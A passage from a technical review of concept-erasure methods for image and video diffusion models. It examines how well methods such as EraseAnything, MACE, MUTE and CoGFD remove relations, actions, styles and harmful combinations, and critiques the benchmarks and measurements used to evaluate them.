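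How much EraseAnything removed depends on how often unedited Flux produced each target, which Jiang and colleagues don't report for the three categories. If the original model drew a recognizable relation in 95% of images, a fall to 40.4% would mean that the edit removed the relation from 57% of those images. If the original rate was only 45%, the edit removed it from just 10%. Image models probably draw a cat more reliably than a hug. If so, the entities started from a higher rate, and the true difference between entities and relations is larger than the 15 points in the table.

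Jiang and colleagues give a baseline rate for violence, the closest of their categories to a relation, although it also covers things like blood. On 235 prompts, a classifier flagged 65.5% of the images from unedited Flux, 64.7% after Concept Ablation and 53.2% after EraseAnything. EraseAnything therefore left more than half of the images flagged, but it reduced the number by about a fifth, while Concept Ablation barely reduced it.

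Another unknown is how many labels CLIP had to choose from. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time with ten labels but half the time with two, in which case Concept Ablation's 49.9% would be no better than chance.

### What is on the lists?

EraseAnything's 40.4% is an average over ten relations, so a developer who wanted to erase hugging would need the separate figure for hugging. The method could have weakened every relation by a similar amount, or removed six completely and failed on the other four. If "in" and "on" had survived in every image, they alone would account for 20 of the 40.4 points.

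The ten relations have little in common. Shaking hands, kissing, hugging and standing back to back each involve two bodies in a recognizable pose, and a developer might have a reason to erase one of them. Holding usually involves a person and an object. Jumping and burrowing need only one participant, so they are actions rather than relations between entities.

"In", "on" and "amidst" describe positions, and it is hard to see why anyone would want to erase them. A low score for "on" would mean that the model had trouble drawing cups on tables and hats on heads, which would make it less useful to most people.

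The two papers' lists of abstractions are even less consistent. Eight of the ten abstractions in Fan and colleagues' preprint are painters, while Jiang and colleagues' list consists of explosion, green, yellow, time, two, three, shadow, smoke, dust and environmental simulation. Erasing a number such as three has little in common with erasing Van Gogh's brushwork, which may be why abstractions look hardest to erase in Fan and colleagues' results and easiest in Jiang and colleagues'.

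The figures for abstractions therefore can't stand in for artistic styles, but Jiang and colleagues also tested two styles directly, with 50 prompts each. After EraseAnything was applied, a classifier with 129 styles never ranked Van Gogh or Picasso first. The erased artist was among its top three guesses for 2% of the Van Gogh prompts and 14% of the Picasso prompts. These two styles seem much easier to erase from Flux than the average relation. The comparison is rough, though, because the style classifier had many more wrong answers to choose from than CLIP may have had for relations, and there is again no rate for the unedited model.

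Fan and colleagues' larger test with 200 artists suggests a much smaller difference. EraseAnything++ had a gap of 6.6 for artists and 7.1 for relations, and ESD-u's gap was close to zero for both. Whether relations are harder to erase than styles on Flux depends on which of the two measurements one trusts, and neither is good enough to settle the question.

### Who is hugging whom?

All these results rely on CLIP, which is poor at distinguishing who does what to whom. CLIP is trained to match each image with its own caption from a batch of mostly unrelated ones. If only one caption in the batch mentions a boy and a dog, CLIP can match it to the right image without identifying which of them is hugging the other.

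*Winoground*, a 2022 benchmark by Thrush and colleagues, tests this with pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Each caption has its own picture. CLIP chose the right picture for both captions in only about one pair in ten, fewer than the one in four expected from random guessing. People did so in nearly nine in ten. Some pairs are difficult for other reasons, such as unusual images, but the gap between CLIP and people is very large.

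This weakness matters more for some relations than others. A hug looks quite different from a handshake, so CLIP can probably tell them apart in many pictures. Handshakes are also mutual, so there is no direction to get wrong. For "on", direction is essential. Pictures of a cat on a box and a box on a cat contain the same objects, and CLIP may score both highly for either caption. An edited model that swapped the two would then seem to have preserved the relation.

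EraseAnything and EraseAnything++ have a related problem because both shuffle the words of the prompt during training. Jiang and colleagues defend this by arguing that Flux is largely insensitive to word order. Their evidence is a single prompt, "A red car driving on a beautiful mountain highway". When they scrambled its words, Flux still drew a red car on a mountain highway.

That prompt is a poor test for relations because its words fit together in only one sensible way, with the car driving on the highway. "A boy hugging a dog" still makes sense with the boy and the dog swapped. If Flux ignored word order, it would draw the same range of pictures for both versions, and no edit could be shown to erase one and keep the other. If Flux does use word order, training on scrambled prompts probably makes the edit treat the two versions alike.

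### Can the unedited model draw it?

A test can show that a relation was erased only if the original model could draw it. Before testing the parts of their training loss, Fan and colleagues removed celebrities whom Flux could not portray accurately, leaving 100 names. They don't describe doing the same for relations.

FLUX.1 [dev], the version used in the erasure tests, often gets spatial relations wrong even before anything is erased. *GenEval*, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether a model can place one object to the left or right of another, or above or below it, and uses an object detector to check the positions. In the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), FLUX.1 [dev] got only about a fifth of these prompts right, although it drew both objects for about four fifths of the simpler prompts that didn't specify positions. Qwen-Image, which was new at the time, got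 about three quarters of the positions right.

FLUX.1 would therefore fail to draw "to the left of" roughly 80% of the time before any erasure, so an edit that did nothing would appear to work in most tests. The same test would be worth running on Qwen-Image. These figures don't apply directly to hugging, because hugs are common in photographs. FLUX.1 may well draw two people hugging reliably but often fail to draw a dog hugging a boy, which is much rarer.

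### Leaving out the verb

*GrOCE* has several sets of pictures with actions that look more encouraging. It erases running from "The little boy is running", smiling from "A man is smiling", and violence from "Two men are fighting". Only the last example involves two participants.

In these examples, *GrOCE* edits the prompt and leaves the image model unchanged. It finds the vocabulary entries closest in meaning to the target, removes matching words from the prompt, and gives the model what is left. With "fighting" removed, the last prompt describes little more than two men, though the model can still draw a fight.

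The same approach would probably stop many prompts that contain "hugging", and perhaps "embracing" or "cuddling". It would work less well on "a boy with his arms around a dog", since removing "arms" or "around" would affect many other prompts. It also could not erase hugs in only one direction, because without the verb, "a boy hugging a dog" and "a dog hugging a boy" become nearly the same list of words.

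*GrOCE* reports no measurements for running, smiling or the two fighting men, so these are only illustrations. It does give CLIP scores for two broader targets. The score for violence fell from 29.2 to 19.3 and the score for shooting from 27.4 to 16.2. These drops are unsurprising if the words describing the target never reach the model.

### What a sound test needs

A test of whether a method can erase hugging has to begin with a decision about what counts as the target. A developer may want to remove all hugs, or only pictures in which a boy hugs a dog. The two aims call for different results on the same prompts:

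| Prompt | If the target is all hugging | If the target is a boy hugging a dog |
|---|---|---|
| A boy hugging a dog | Boy and dog, no hug | Boy and dog, no hug |
| A boy with his arms around a dog | Boy and dog, no hug | Boy and dog, no hug |
| A dog hugging a boy | Boy and dog, no hug | The dog still hugs the boy |
| Two friends hugging | Two friends, no hug | The friends still hug |
| A boy carrying a dog | No change | No change |
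| A boy walking beside a dog | No change | No change |

The prompt with the roles swapped tests whether a method distinguishes the two directions of hugging. The prompts about carrying and walking keep the same participants and change the relation. Without these prompts, a model that had stopped putting boys and dogs in the same picture would get a perfect score for erasure. Carrying is especially useful because it also involves arms around a dog, so a method that erases hugging too broadly will probably damage it.

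A test should first run every prompt on the unedited model, using the same random starting noise as for the edited one. It should leave out prompts that the unedited model rarely draws correctly, or at least report them separately. Older models may rarely draw "a dog hugging a boy" correctly, in which case the test can't provide evidence about direction. Each relation also needs its own result, with enough images to support it. With 100 images, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

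People or a capable vision-language model should then judge separately whether each picture contains a boy, whether it contains a dog, and whether the two are hugging, and if so, who has their arms around whom. If they were asked only whether the image matches the prompt, their answers wouldn't distinguish a missing hug from a missing dog, and a method that produced an unrecognizable tangle of limbs would get credit too.

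Existing studies provide some groundwork for judging whether a relation has been erased. Fan and colleagues had 20 people rate how cleanly each method erased the entities, abstractions and relations, but they report the ratings for all three categories together. Jiang and colleagues warn that detectors and classifiers miss subtle cases and can't always tell a clear depiction from a damaged one. They gave people and GPT-5 the same scoring guide, in which a picture gets the top mark for following a prompt only if it matches the prompt's relations as well as its attributes. They rated only images made after concepts had been brought back, but the same guide would work for rating the erasure itself.

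A vision-language model can also confuse roles, so its answers should be checked against human answers on a sample of the images, including some with the roles swapped. If it can't reliably tell a boy hugging a dog from a dog hugging a boy in images from the unedited model, it can't be used to test whether an edit has erased only one of them.

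## Where does a model keep styles, identities and actions?

If a model kept Van Gogh's brushwork in one set of layers and hugging in another, an edit to the first set could erase the style and barely affect the hug. That would help explain why one method doesn't suit every kind of concept. To test for this separation, researchers disturb one part of a model at a time and see how the picture changes. This shows which parts the model needs to draw something, but some of those parts may only pass information along rather than store it.

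### Tracing concepts through Stable Diffusion

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing, a technique researchers had earlier used to find facts in language models. The model generates a picture three times. The first run is normal. In the second, random noise corrupts the vectors for the words of interest, such as "Van Gogh", and the picture stops matching the prompt. The third repeats the second, but with one layer's activations restored from the first run. If that alone brings back Van Gogh's style, the layer carries information about it. Basu and colleagues used CLIP scores to decide whether a picture matched its prompt again.

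They traced objects, styles, colours and actions. They left out viewpoints and numbers of objects because the unedited model often got these wrong. In the U-Net, many layers could restore each kind of concept, and which layers did so varied by kind. The first self-attention layer restored styles but not objects, colours or actions. The cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored actions but none of the other three. Much of the information was in self-attention and convolutional layers, which ESD-x, UCE and MACE do not change.

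The text encoder gave a much simpler result. For all four kinds of concept, only the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject mattered. Basu and colleagues edited a single matrix there and removed styles and objects in under a second, while the same edit in other layers had no useful effect. They didn't try to erase an action this way.

This is the most direct evidence that Stable Diffusion handles actions and styles differently, but it covers only very simple actions. The 56 prompts combined 14 animals with eating, running, sitting or sprinting, as in "a tiger running". None involved two participants, so it is unclear whether the middle layer matters for interactions such as hugging.

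The single location in the text encoder was also specific to early models. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found no equivalent in Stable Diffusion XL, which combines two text encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They therefore tried a more direct test, giving most cross-attention layers a prompt for an object in an artist's style and a few adjacent layers the same prompt with "painting" in place of the artist. If the style disappears, those few layers control it.

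The table shows where the controlling group of two to five layers begins. "Facts" are things like who the British monarch is, so they are the closest category to identities.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Layer 8 | Layer 6 | Layer 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Layer 8 | Layer 8 | Layer 7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Layer 45 | Layer 15 | Layer 45 |

Styles and objects are far apart in Stable Diffusion XL, which has 70 of these layers, but begin at the same layer in Stable Diffusion 2.1. In DeepFloyd, the location varies even within one category, since the British monarch depended on layers from 6 onwards and the US president on layers from 12 onwards. A developer would have to repeat the search for every new model and, for some models, for every new target.

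Two later results also suggest that styles depend on a small part of the U-Net. *SAeUron* (2025) reports that bypassing a single cross-attention block removed the style almost entirely, whereas bypassing the block most important for objects left them damaged but still visible. *Concept Acupuncturist* summarizes earlier work on SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, in which one block controlled the overall composition and a later block refined colour and style. A hug depends on how two bodies are arranged, so the composition block would be a natural place to look for it.

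### Characters, animals and painters in transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues did a similar search in three newer models, PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX (*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, 2025). They ranked the blocks in each model by how much the target's tokens add to the image patches. Then they gave the top blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" instead of "the Batman walking through a desert", and checked whether Batman still appeared in the image.

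The test set covers 1,108 artists' styles, 50 kinds of unsafe content, 40 animals, 31 copyrighted characters, 30 celebrities and 20 landmarks. In FLUX, using neutral prompts in the top blocks removed characters, celebrities and landmarks much more effectively than it removed animals. Animals and characters are both entities, so dividing concepts into styles, entities, relations and combinations doesn't predict very well how concentrated a concept is.

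Styles also differ in how many blocks must be changed to remove them. In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, using neutral prompts in four blocks removed the recognizable style of about 80% of the artists. Picasso typically took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh about twelve. These counts depend on where one draws the line for a recognizable style. Changing six blocks lowered the average style-similarity score only from 0.848 to 0.778, so on average much of the resemblance to the artist remained. Of all runs of six adjacent blocks, the best lowered the score to 0.767, so no such group was much better than the blocks chosen by the ranking.

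Knowing roughly where a model keeps a style does help to erase it. Zarei and colleagues applied Concept Ablation's training to just five of PixArt-α's blocks, for the 30 artists whose styles the model imitated best. This erased the styles about as well as training every block, did less damage to other concepts, and was 15–20% faster. They did not test actions or relations.

The best place to edit can be hard to identify even for a single object. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, searched the text encoder of Wan2.2, a video model, for the block where each target was easiest to separate from everything else. This search gave block 2 for a springer spaniel, block 6 for a parachute and block 18 for nudity. A coarser search by trial and error gave blocks 12, 8 and 16 instead. Editing block 12 removed the dog from every frame, and editing block 2 left it in 4.8%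 of them. Since edits ten blocks apart both work, it makes little sense to say that the dog is stored in a single block.

In *TexTailor*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 633 prompts about colours, shapes and spatial relationships, and ran them on Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image while changing one block at a time. They removed the block, blanked its text input, or doubled the strength of that input. A vision-language model then answered questions about the pictures.

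All three kinds of prompt responded in much the same way. Blanking the text did the most harm in roughly the first 20 blocks, and the last blocks mainly refined details. This suggests that spatial relations don't have blocks of their own, since changing such blocks should have hurt spatial relations more than it hurt colours. However, each block contains many attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run in parallel, and this test can't detect differences between heads in the same block.

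### How a model puts a square above a circle

Single attention heads are easier to study in a small model. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained transformers from scratch to draw two simple shapes in one of eight spatial relations, from prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". Some models used T5 as the text encoder. Others used a much cruder encoder that gives each word a fixed random vector and adds a marker for its position in the prompt.

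With random vectors, two heads did most of the work. The first compares the relation word with each position in the image, using

(W_q p)ᵀ (W_k r)

where p is the vector for a position, r is the vector for the relation word, and W_q and W_k are the head's query and key matrices. For "above", this number rises smoothly towards the top of the picture. The head uses it to mark the region where the first object belongs. The second head then reads the word "square" and draws a square in the marked region.

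Blocking the first head's access to the relation word cut the accuracy of spatial relations from 67% to 33%. Doing the same with other heads made almost no difference. Blocking the second head's access to the shape word cut the accuracy of shapes from 90% to 76%. A relation can therefore depend mostly on one small component, at least in a model that draws only squares, circles and triangles.

The T5 models worked differently, because T5 mixes information between words before the image model receives them. Blocking the relation word had little effect, but blocking the word for the second shape cut the accuracy of shapes and relations by 50%. The vector for the second shape, "circle", already contained the information that something was above it, and the image model got the relation from that vector.

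Wang and colleagues confirmed this by changing the vector directly. They subtracted the part of the second shape's vector that stood for "lower left" and added three times the part for "lower right". The objects moved to match, and their shapes and colours stayed the same.

MACE's result with the puppy was a hint that Stable Diffusion works this way. If Flux did too, an edit to the vector for "hugging" would miss the information about the hug stored in the vector for "dog". But the arithmetic suggests that an edit could subtract a relation from an object's vector and leave the object intact.

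The T5 version was also sensitive to small changes in wording. Adding "the" before the second object lowered relation accuracy from 81% to 50% in the largest model, while accuracy in the version with random vectors rose from 84% to 86%. If a relation depends this much on exact wording, an edit that works for one phrasing may not work for another.

Large models seem to be more flexible. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, replaced each word's vector with an average of that word's vectors from unrelated sentences, all with the word in the same position. The averaged vector for an object can't contain a relation from the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 [schnell] and FLUX.2 [klein] followed prompts, including those about spatial relations, about as well as with the normal vectors. These models must therefore be able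 to work out a relation from the separate words and their order.

That doesn't mean they normally do it this way. When the vector for "circle" contains the relation, the image model may use it. Wang and colleagues also examined PixArt-Sigma, an existing model, and found spatial information in both the relation word and the object words. The check was limited because the model drew only 8 of 30 pairs of objects with any real success. If large models can get the relation from either the relation word or the object words, an edit has to block both sources.

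The experiment by Spingarn and colleagues also counts against Jiang and colleagues' claim that Flux is largely insensitive to word order. The models generated different images for prompts that differ only in word order, such as "a white box on a black box" and "a black box on a white box". When EraseAnything shuffles the words during training, it therefore removes information that Flux can use.

### Erasing a kick from a video

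The most detailed work on erasing actions is on video models. In *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*, Liu and Zhang (2026) first looked for where Wan2.1, a video transformer with separate cross-attention layers, gets its information about an action, and then tried to remove the action. They scored each action with X-CLIP, a version of CLIP for video. The table shows how far each score fell, so a negative number means the action became stronger.

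| Intervention | Kick | Push | Bite | Punch | Slap | Headbutt | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb silenced | 0.72 | 1.53 | 1.07 | −0.10 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| ESD | 0.18 | −0.05 | 1.64 | −0.67 | −0.30 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| MUTE | 0.21 | 0.98 | 1.79 | −0.08 | 2.83 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

In the first row, Liu and Zhang set the verb's vectors to zero in all 30 cross-attention layers. This clearly weakened pushing and biting but had no effect on punching. Perhaps the vectors for other words in the prompt also carried the meaning of "punching", as the vector for "circle" carried "above" in the small T5 models. This is plausible because Wan2.1 uses a text encoder related to T5, but the experiment didn't test it.

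They then interfered with the model's sense of time. Wan2.1 gives every frame a position in time, and they scaled these positions down until all the frames shared one. The videos became nearly static. The kick was gone, but so was the movement of the camera and the background, which makes this useless for erasing one action. (Liu and Zhang judged this by eye and give no scores.)

The second row shows Liu and Zhang's results from adapting ESD to Wan2.1. After 1,000 steps, ESD's own training loss had fallen by about 97% for each action, but the average score fell by only 0.23, and punching and slapping became stronger. They trained only the cross-attention layers, as ESD-x does, and didn't try an equivalent of ESD-u.

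Their explanation for the gap involves classifier-free guidance. Let δ be the action's share of the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. If an edit removes a fraction ρ of it, (1 − ρ)δ remains. Guidance multiplies this by the guidance scale s, so that

s(1 − ρ)δ

enters the video at every step. With s = 5 and ρ = 0.8, the remnant is 5 × 0.2δ = δ, as large as the whole contribution was before guidance.

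Liu and Zhang call this "one possible reading", but it overlooks that guidance also multiplied the action in the unedited model, where it came to 5δ, so the edit still removed 80% of it. Guidance can make a small remnant visible, but it can't explain why ESD removed so little or why two actions became stronger.

The fall in the loss must therefore overstate how much of the action disappeared. This could happen if the action is only a small part of what the prompt contributes. ESD's loss covers the whole prediction, so the trained model could match its target almost perfectly for the people and the room and still get the kick wrong. Liu and Zhang point out that the loss doesn't determine ρ, and that longer or more targeted training might do better.

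### MUTE: subtracting the action at every step

Their own method, MUTE, leaves the weights alone and estimates the action's contribution afresh at each step of generation. It makes one prediction with the normal prompt, c, and another with a neutral prompt, c̃, in which the average of all the text vectors replaces the verb's vectors. The difference is the estimated contribution of the action:

d = v(z, t, c) − v(z, t, c̃)

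This difference is large where the action takes place, such as around a kicking leg, and small elsewhere. MUTE turns its size at each position into a mask M, which is 1 at the largest value and close to 0 over most of the picture. It then replaces the prediction for the prompt with

v(z, t, c) − αM ⊙ d

and applies guidance as usual. With α = 5, the default, the subtraction exactly cancels d where M is 0.2. Where M is 1, it goes much further and pushes the video away from the action by four times the estimated contribution. Liu and Zhang use a value above 1 because other words can carry part of the action too, so d probably underestimates it.

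The extra prediction makes generation about 47% slower. MUTE also works only if the prompt contains a listed word for the action. Otherwise the software generates the video normally, so "a man swings his foot into a door" would presumably still produce a kick if the list contained only "kick" and its variants.

On the six actions above, MUTE lowered the score by an average of 0.99, compared with 0.23 for ESD. In a larger test with 20 actions, the average reductions were 1.24 for MUTE, 1.09 for VideoEraser (a method designed for objects and other static concepts), 0.33 for ESD and 0.09 for UCE. Seventeen people compared MUTE with VideoEraser without knowing which was which. MUTE got 57.9% of the votes for suppressing the action better, VideoEraser got 12.1%, and the rest were undecided.

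The scores for individual actions are much less reliable than these averages. MUTE's result for punching was −0.08 in the first test and +3.81 in the second, the best result for any action in that test. The larger test used at most three prompts per action, so a change of prompts could easily produce such a swing. It could also explain why ESD made slapping slightly stronger in the first test and slightly weaker in the second, though ESD made punching stronger both times.

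Random directions also lower the score, which makes even the averages harder to interpret. For five of the actions, Liu and Zhang replaced d with a random direction of the same size, and the score fell by 1.19, compared with 1.84 for d. About two thirds of the measured effect can therefore come from disturbing the video by the same amount, without any information about the action. The remaining third is evidence that MUTE has found something specific to the action.

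MUTE did less well on CogVideoX. The average score for the 20 actions fell from 0.90 to 0.61, but shooting became stronger, with its score rising from 2.03 to 3.00. CogVideoX is the more relevant of the two models for anyone hoping to use MUTE on Flux, because it processes text and video in one joint attention layer, as Flux does with text and images.

### From moving pictures to still ones

Some of these findings can't apply to still images. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) reports that some heads in video transformers link different frames and others work within a frame, and that the heads linking frames follow movement more accurately. A model for still images has only one frame, so it has no heads that link frames and no positions in time. It has to show an action such as a kick as a pose, which makes some actions hard to tell apart. A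 photograph of someone pushing a door may look just like one of someone leaning on it.

Image and video models take in text and apply guidance in similar ways. MUTE's formula does not require video, so a developer could try it on Flux with "hugging" as the listed word. Because MUTE computes d from the user's prompt, it would estimate the particular hug in a prompt about a boy hugging a dog. It would do the same for a dog hugging a boy, so erasing only one of the two would need a separate check on who is hugging whom. Liu and Zhang did not test still images or hugging, and their 20 actions are all violent or rough.

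The evidence doesn't show whether relations are more or less spread out within a model than styles, so it doesn't support the claim that relations are harder to erase because they are more spread out. In Stable Diffusion's U-Net, styles and simple actions were both spread over many layers. In one small transformer, a spatial relation depended largely on a single head, while Van Gogh's style took about twelve of PixArt-α's 28 blocks. These two results come from different models and methods, so they can't be compared directly.

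The method of Zarei and colleagues could be used to compare relations and styles fairly. A researcher would give a few of a model's blocks the prompt "a boy standing next to a dog" and the rest "a boy hugging a dog", then count how many blocks need the first prompt before the hug disappears. The same test could be run on the same model for a hundred painters. Because painters differ widely from each other, the test would also need many relations. The number of blocks for hugging might be closer to the number for Picasso's style than to the number for "above".

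## Can a combination be erased while its parts survive?

When harmless concepts become a problem only together, as with a child, drinking and wine, Nie and colleagues define the target as a conjunction of concepts,

m = c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ c_k

where ∧ means "and". In "kids drink wine", the three concepts are kids, drink and wine. The edit should make the model much less likely to depict the theme that the combination expresses, here underage drinking, and leave it almost as good as before at everything else. A method therefore also has to cover phrases such as "boys drink beer", which has only the verb in common with the first one.

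### Why ordinary erasure takes the parts too

Erasing "kids" would also prevent pictures of birthday parties, and erasing "drink" would prevent pictures of anyone having a glass of water. Erasing "wine" would degrade pictures of vineyards but still allow pictures of beer.

UCE's arithmetic suggests that targeting the whole phrase would also go wrong, although it looks more promising. Suppose the target is "a child drinking wine", and its cosine is 0.8 with "a child drinking milk" but only 0.3 with "a teenager with a cocktail". With the same penalty as in the earlier example, the edit closes 91% of the gap for the target, 73% for the milk prompt and 27% for the cocktail prompt, so the harmless prompt would change far more than the one that expresses the theme.

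Zhang, Fan and colleagues measured this kind of damage with UnlearnCanvas, using targets such as dogs in Van Gogh's style. The table gives their results, in percent, for five of the nine methods they tested. Higher is better throughout.

| Method | Combination erased | Same style kept for other objects | Same object kept in other styles | Unrelated prompts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91.4 | 4.9 | 14.7 | 84.4 |
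| UCE | 76.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 35.4 |
| Concept Ablation | 47.9 | 10.1 | 56.4 | 81.5 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 45.4 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 83.3 |
| SalUn | 42.2 | 62.5 | 70.9 | 87.3 |

ESD erased the combination most reliably, but it nearly always erased the style and the object too. It still scored 84% on unrelated prompts, so a developer who tested only those would miss the problem. None of the nine methods erased the combination more than half the time while keeping each part more than half the time.

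### From one phrase to a theme

CoGFD, the method of Nie and colleagues, begins by expanding the developer's phrase into a graph of related phrases. Two agents based on GPT-4 do this together. One, the Generator, splits the phrase into its parts and proposes equivalent and narrower phrases. The other, the Reviewer, looks for mistakes and sends the graph back until it finds none. For "kids drink wine", they produced the following:

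| Phrase | Equivalent | Listed as narrower |
|---|---|---|
| Kids drink wine | Children consume wine | Juvenile consumes alcoholic drink, minor imbibes wine, youth drinks alcoholic beverages, child consumes alcohol |
| Kid | Child | Infant, toddler, preschooler, school-age child, adolescent |
| Drink | Consume | Consume liquid, sip, imbibe, gulp |
| Wine | Alcohol | Alcoholic beverage, red wine, white wine, rosé, sparkling wine |

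The Generator first wrote "youth drinks beverage", and the Reviewer corrected it. If the phrase had stayed, the next stage would have trained the model to avoid generating images of teenagers drinking lemonade.

The Reviewer missed other errors. Alcohol is not equivalent to wine, and "child consumes alcohol" is broader than "kids drink wine", not narrower. These mistakes probably help in this case, because the broader phrases extend the edit to beer and spirits. With a different theme, similar mistakes could extend the edit to harmless pictures.

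The software then picks one of the new combinations at random and has the agents expand it too. Nie and colleagues used two rounds for harmful themes and one for object-style pairs.

### Pushing the whole and holding the parts

The second stage trains the model's cross-attention layers. Each time, it draws a combination from the graph, such as "minor imbibes wine", and looks up its parts. It then measures how far the edited model's predictions for a prompt p have moved from the original's:

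D(p) = Σ_t ‖ε_θ(z, t, p) − ε₀(z, t, p)‖

The sum covers only the noisiest steps. For a combination m with parts c_i, the training minimizes

α exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) exp(Σ_i D(c_i))

The first term shrinks as the predictions for the combination move away from the original, and the second grows if the predictions for the parts move. Nie and colleagues set α to 0.1, so the second term gets nine times the weight of the first.

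Before training, the edited model is identical to the original, every D is zero, and the loss is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. Suppose that training moves "kids drink wine" by 2 and moves "kid", "drink" and "wine" by 0.05 in total. The loss is then

0.1 × e⁻² + 0.9 × e^0.05 ≈ 0.014 + 0.946 = 0.96

which is an improvement. If the parts move by 0.2 instead, the loss is about 1.11, worse than with no edit at all. The first term can never fall by more than 0.1, so any edit that moves the parts by more than about 0.105 in total has a higher loss than the unedited model. The push on the combination also fades as D(m) grows, whereas plain gradient ascent has no such limit.

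The formula doesn't specify what the model should draw instead. A child drinking milk, an adult drinking wine and a child sitting near a bottle would all be good outcomes, but an unrecognizable smear would lower the loss just as well.

CoGFD trains on the noisiest steps because they settle the large features of a picture, including which things appear in it together. MACE avoids those steps for much the same reason. Nie and colleagues compared different ranges of steps by erasing combinations from UnlearnCanvas and measuring CLIP scores:

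| Steps used in training | Score for the combination | Score for its parts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 33.1 | 31.4 |
| 0–250 (least noisy) | 31.0 | 30.2 |
| 250–500 | 31.1 | 30.1 |
| 500–750 | 29.6 | 29.9 |
| 750–1000 (noisiest) | 22.4 | 29.8 |
| 990–1000 only | 23.1 | 30.1 |

Training on the noisiest quarter of the steps lowered the combination's score by almost 11 points and the parts' score by less than 2. Training on only the ten noisiest steps worked nearly as well.

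The graph also affects the results. Without the links from combinations to their parts, the parts' score fell to 25.0 because nothing preserved them. Without the equivalent phrases, the combination's score fell only to 27.7.

### Sketches of cats, children with flowers

The largest test of preservation used 100 pairs of an object and a style, such as a cat in sketch style. Nie and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each method until a classifier recognized neither the object nor the style in pictures of the target pair. They then tested the other pairs. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which the classifier still recognized the object or style in question.

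| Method | Erased object, in other styles | Erased style, with other objects | Other objects, in other styles | Other styles, with other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| CoGFD | 93.7 | 92.2 | 94.6 | 97.5 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 69.4 | 89.7 | 90.1 | 96.1 |
| Concept Ablation | 80.9 | 71.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| ESD | 47.5 | 41.1 | 80.2 | 83.0 |
| UCE | 87.3 | 73.1 | 89.5 | 85.7 |
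| SalUn | 91.6 | 42.8 | 91.4 | 89.1 |

Only CoGFD kept both the object and the style more than 90% of the time. SalUn kept the objects almost as well but lost more than half of the styles, so it seems to have erased sketches of cats largely by erasing the sketch style.

The results for the older methods differ widely from those of Zhang, Fan and colleagues, who used the same benchmark. UCE kept the erased pair's style for other objects 4.5% of the time in their test and 73.1% here. Differences in settings and training length probably account for much of this gap, so it is hard to tell how far CoGFD would outperform a carefully tuned competitor. The stopping rule is also stricter than the definition of the problem. Under the definition, erasure succeeds if the model produces a photograph of a cat instead of a sketch of one, but the rule requires the cat to disappear too.

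There is much less evidence for pairs of objects. Nie and colleagues erased "child and flowers" and show pictures for three prompts about the pair, three about children and three about flowers, but they report no measurements for this test. In the pictures, CoGFD removed the pair and kept each part, and the other methods did worse. They also show a few pictures from prompts that describe a character through ordinary parts, such as a young man in blue tights. After the edit, the model no longer drew a recognizable Superman. If that held up in a larger test, it would help with descriptions that still produce a character after the character's name has been erased.

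### HarmfulCmb: ten themes, a thousand combinations

Nie and colleagues built a dataset, HarmfulCmb, to test whether an edit covers a whole theme. It has 100 combinations for each of ten themes. Five concern minors drinking, smoking, driving, working or using weapons. The others are drink-driving, weapons in schools, pregnant women smoking, and Muslims with pork or with alcohol. ChatGPT wrote the prompts, and people kept the ones that led Stable Diffusion to produce the intended theme.

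For each theme, Nie and colleagues trained every method on one combination, such as "child drinking wine". The edited model then generated five pictures for each of the theme's other 99 combinations, and people checked whether the 495 pictures showed the theme. CoGFD produced the fewest pictures that did, for all ten themes. The paper shows the counts as bar charts without exact figures.

The comparison favours CoGFD because the other methods trained on a single phrase, while CoGFD expanded that phrase into many. UCE accepts a list of targets, so giving it the phrases from the graph would have shown how much of CoGFD's advantage comes from the list and how much from the loss. GPT-4 wrote the graphs and a closely related system wrote the test prompts, so the wording of the two may overlap more than it would with prompts from real users. Because the test counts only pictures that show the theme,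 a model that could no longer draw children would score very well on most of it.

An outside test was much less favourable. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of concepts that are harmless alone but unsafe together, such as a syringe and white powder, which suggest drug use. They tested nine methods on Stable Diffusion XL with ten of these pairs and used an automatic classifier to judge the pictures. All figures are percentages.

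| Method | Unsafe combination avoided | Single concepts drawn | Other pairs drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.8 | 95.9 | 88.5 |
| Negative prompt | 34.1 | 94.5 | 71.8 |
| ESD | 39.9 | 93.3 | 71.9 |
| UCE | 38.6 | 93.1 | 70.2 |
| CoGFD | 37.6 | 95.4 | 74.5 |
| KSCU | 44.6 | 91.3 | 71.4 |

The model still produced the unsafe combination in 62% of pictures after CoGFD and in slightly fewer after ESD. CoGFD's advantage was that it hardly harmed the model's ability to draw single concepts. The model got worse at drawing other pairs that shared nothing with the target, but this happened with every method in the table, so CoGFD's loss function is probably not the cause.

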